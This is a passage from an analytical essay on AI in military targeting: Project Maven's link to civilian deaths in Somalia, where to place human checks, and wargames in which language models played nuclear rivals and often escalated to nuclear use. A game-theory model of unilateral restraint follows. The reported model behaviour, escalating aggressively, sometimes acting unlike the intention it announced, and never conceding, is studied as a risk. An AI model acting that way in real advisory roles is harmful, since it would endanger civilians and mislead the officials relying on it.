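Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance, because there were so few strikes in the first period.

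The rules also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted the requirement of near certainty, according to The Intercept (2019). Officials lower down the chain of command could also approve strikes. Attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles, The Intercept (2025) reported. A drone pilot and strike analyst who served there in 2018 recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. The looser rules also covered about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

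Maven may have contributed by helping staff find more targets, which was one of its purposes. If so, it could have raised the number of civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate. But *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version published by Airwars, notes that the number of strikes it aided is classified. Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows the software reduced harm. That is fair, but these figures can't rule out a modest reduction, because looser rules might have hidden it.

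The military may not have the records to settle such questions. When Airwars asked about a strike that killed a student, Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, Centcom first found "no indication" that AI had played a part in the targeting, then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that Moore had linked to AI. Any serious study of speed and civilian harm would need every strike file to record what the software contributed.

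### Moving control upstream

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the usual debate puts the human at the wrong point in the process. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he calls a last-minute human override the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors. The person making that override is under stress, has little time and knows no more than the system does.

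Santoro gives the example of a patrol or drone crew that sees a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The crew has to judge the van by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a stressed operator to do better. He wants leaders to decide in advance how many missed threats are acceptable for each harmless van attacked. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, instead of second-guessing each target.

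Something similar happened in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

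The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that didn't establish who was in it. With American troops about 300 metres away, the commander may have had no time to find out. Santoro's approach looks better here than a late pause, because designers could have decided months earlier that such an alert must read "vehicle detected, occupants unknown", and leaders could have decided what a vehicle has to do before anyone may attack it.

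Much of the other evidence also supports him. The threshold H/(H + B) depends on a judgment about how bad each mistake is, and a duty officer at 02:40 is badly placed to make it. In the experiment with photographs of food, people who saw the AI's advice from the start accepted most of its wrong suggestions. Correcting the Minab record in 2019 would have caused no delay in 2026.

But Santoro's argument depends on the operator having no information that the system lacks. The closer look at the report on the Chinese ship evidently revealed an error by the chatbot, and a reviewer who found the Minab school's website would have learned something missing from the official record. Engineers could teach a model to recognise a soccer pitch, but that doesn't help if the model in use can't do it yet. Santoro's argument is convincing for the bare "Approve" button and the countdown, which add no information,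 but much less so for a check that brings in a new source. He also offers no data to support ranking the late check last.

Watching for systemic failure is also slow. Staff would need to know the true outcome of about 150 strikes to have a good chance of noticing that the share of wrong strikes had doubled from 5% to 10%. A single school among 1,000 genuine targets wouldn't show up as a trend.

Upstream decisions also affect far more people. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson said that every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System. A default setting would therefore protect or endanger civilians in all of those places, depending on how well it was chosen. The officials who choose the settings can be under pressure too, especially when their government wants an overwhelming first assault.

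Santoro's argument is a reason to move most of crisis mode to an earlier stage, but not to abandon it. Leaders should set the thresholds and triggers before a war, and staff should do most of the checking when they add a target to the list. This also weakens the argument that the slower side would lose, because work done in peacetime doesn't delay decisions in battle. A late check is still worth having when the operator has a few minutes and can reach a source that the system hasn't used.

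### Crises played by people and by language models

Nobody seems to have run a public wargame in which one side uses crisis mode and the other doesn't. The existing games test the argument less directly.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020), published by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future in which both sides relied on AI and autonomous weapons. Players represented the United States, China and other countries. The speed of the weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. A single wargame can't show how often either would happen. But this one suggests that crisis mode carries a risk, because a rival who sees a force switch its checks off may take this as preparation for an attack.

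Later researchers replaced the people with language models. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, all now obsolete, run simulated countries over a series of turns. All five escalated in some way, often unpredictably, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. These studies are a warning against asking a language model what to do in a crisis, but they didn't test whether more time helps.

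Payne's own study comes closer. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 stands for nuclear signalling, such as alerts, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

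GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions, so a deadline did not make every model escalate further.

The games don't show that haste makes models dangerous. The games with deadlines had different stories from those without, including a threat to a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. Playing each story with and without a deadline would have been a better test. The deadline also limited the number of turns, not the time for thought, and the models went through the same steps each turn in both conditions. A model that was about to lose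 also had little reason to account for retaliation after the last turn, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences.

The games still suggest that it would be safer for a government to keep the length of a pause private. If it announces that it will hold its fire for exactly 24 hours, a rival that fears losing may act just before the deadline.

Predictable restraint also did badly. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced mild actions and then took them, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. This is the study's best evidence for the view that slowing down invites attack. But GPT-5.2 kept choosing mild actions even after it had worked out that its opponents were exploiting them, whereas a force in crisis mode could respond as hard as before once it had checked that a report was true. A rival might mistake checking for restraint, so the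 government should make clear that a check can end in a strike.

Tough responses did not work well either. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Real leaders have made concessions in nuclear crises, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The games may therefore understate how well threats work on people, and newer models may behave differently.

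### When can one side hold back alone?

Whether a country can afford to slow down by itself depends on four quantities. Let F be its gain from being faster than a rival who checks, and L its loss from being slower than a rival who rushes. Let M be the expected cost to it of its own mistakes if it rushes, and S the harm it suffers from the rival's mistakes if the rival rushes. If both rush, neither is faster. The country's results are then:

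| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country checks | 0 | −L − S |
| Country rushes | F − M | −M − S |

If the rival checks, the country does better by checking too as long as M is larger than F. If the rival rushes, the country does better by checking as long as M is larger than L. S doesn't affect the choice because the country suffers it whether it checks or rushes. Each side therefore ignores the harm that its own mistakes do to the other, even when that is the greatest harm.

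Suppose M = 4 and S = 3 for both sides. Three invented situations then come out very differently:

| Situation | F | L | Better choice if the rival checks | Better choice if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets in a slow crisis | 1 | 2 | Check (0 against −3) | Check (−5 against −7) |
| Two forces on alert near each other | 2 | 6 | Check (0 against −2) | Rush (−7 against −9) |
| A first strike could disarm either side | 6 | 9 | Rush (2 against 0) | Rush (−7 against −12) |

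When targets are fixed, a country should take time to check before striking, even if its rival doesn't, because its own mistakes would hurt it more than speed would help. It can do this without a treaty or trust in its rival. Most deliberate targeting probably falls into this category, so a military could adopt crisis mode for those strikes now and still exempt its missile defences.

When two forces are on alert near each other, checking is best only if the rival checks too. Both sides can settle into checking, where each gets 0, or into rushing, where each gets −7. The outcome depends on whether each believes the other will wait, so a direct line between commanders or more distance between ships could lead both to check. Payne's games include a rough parallel. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, though one side slowly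 lost territory. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

If a first strike could disarm either side, both will rush and each will get −7, although both would be better off if they both checked. A promise to check isn't enough, because each side gains 2 by breaking it while the other keeps it. They would need an agreement they could verify and enforce, but software settings are very hard to verify.

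Cleaner data reduces mistakes, which makes a fast war less harmful but also weakens each side's selfish reason to slow down. Suppose better databases reduce M from 4 to 1. When two forces are on alert, F is 2, so rushing becomes the better choice even against a rival who checks.

A country can also reduce L, which is often more useful than matching a rival's speed. It can spread its aircraft over several airfields, build stronger shelters or keep a backup link to its commanders. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines hidden at sea can wait for radar to confirm a warning, because a first strike would not destroy its ability to respond. If such measures reduced L from 6 to 3 for the force on alert, the country would do better to check even if its rival rushed.
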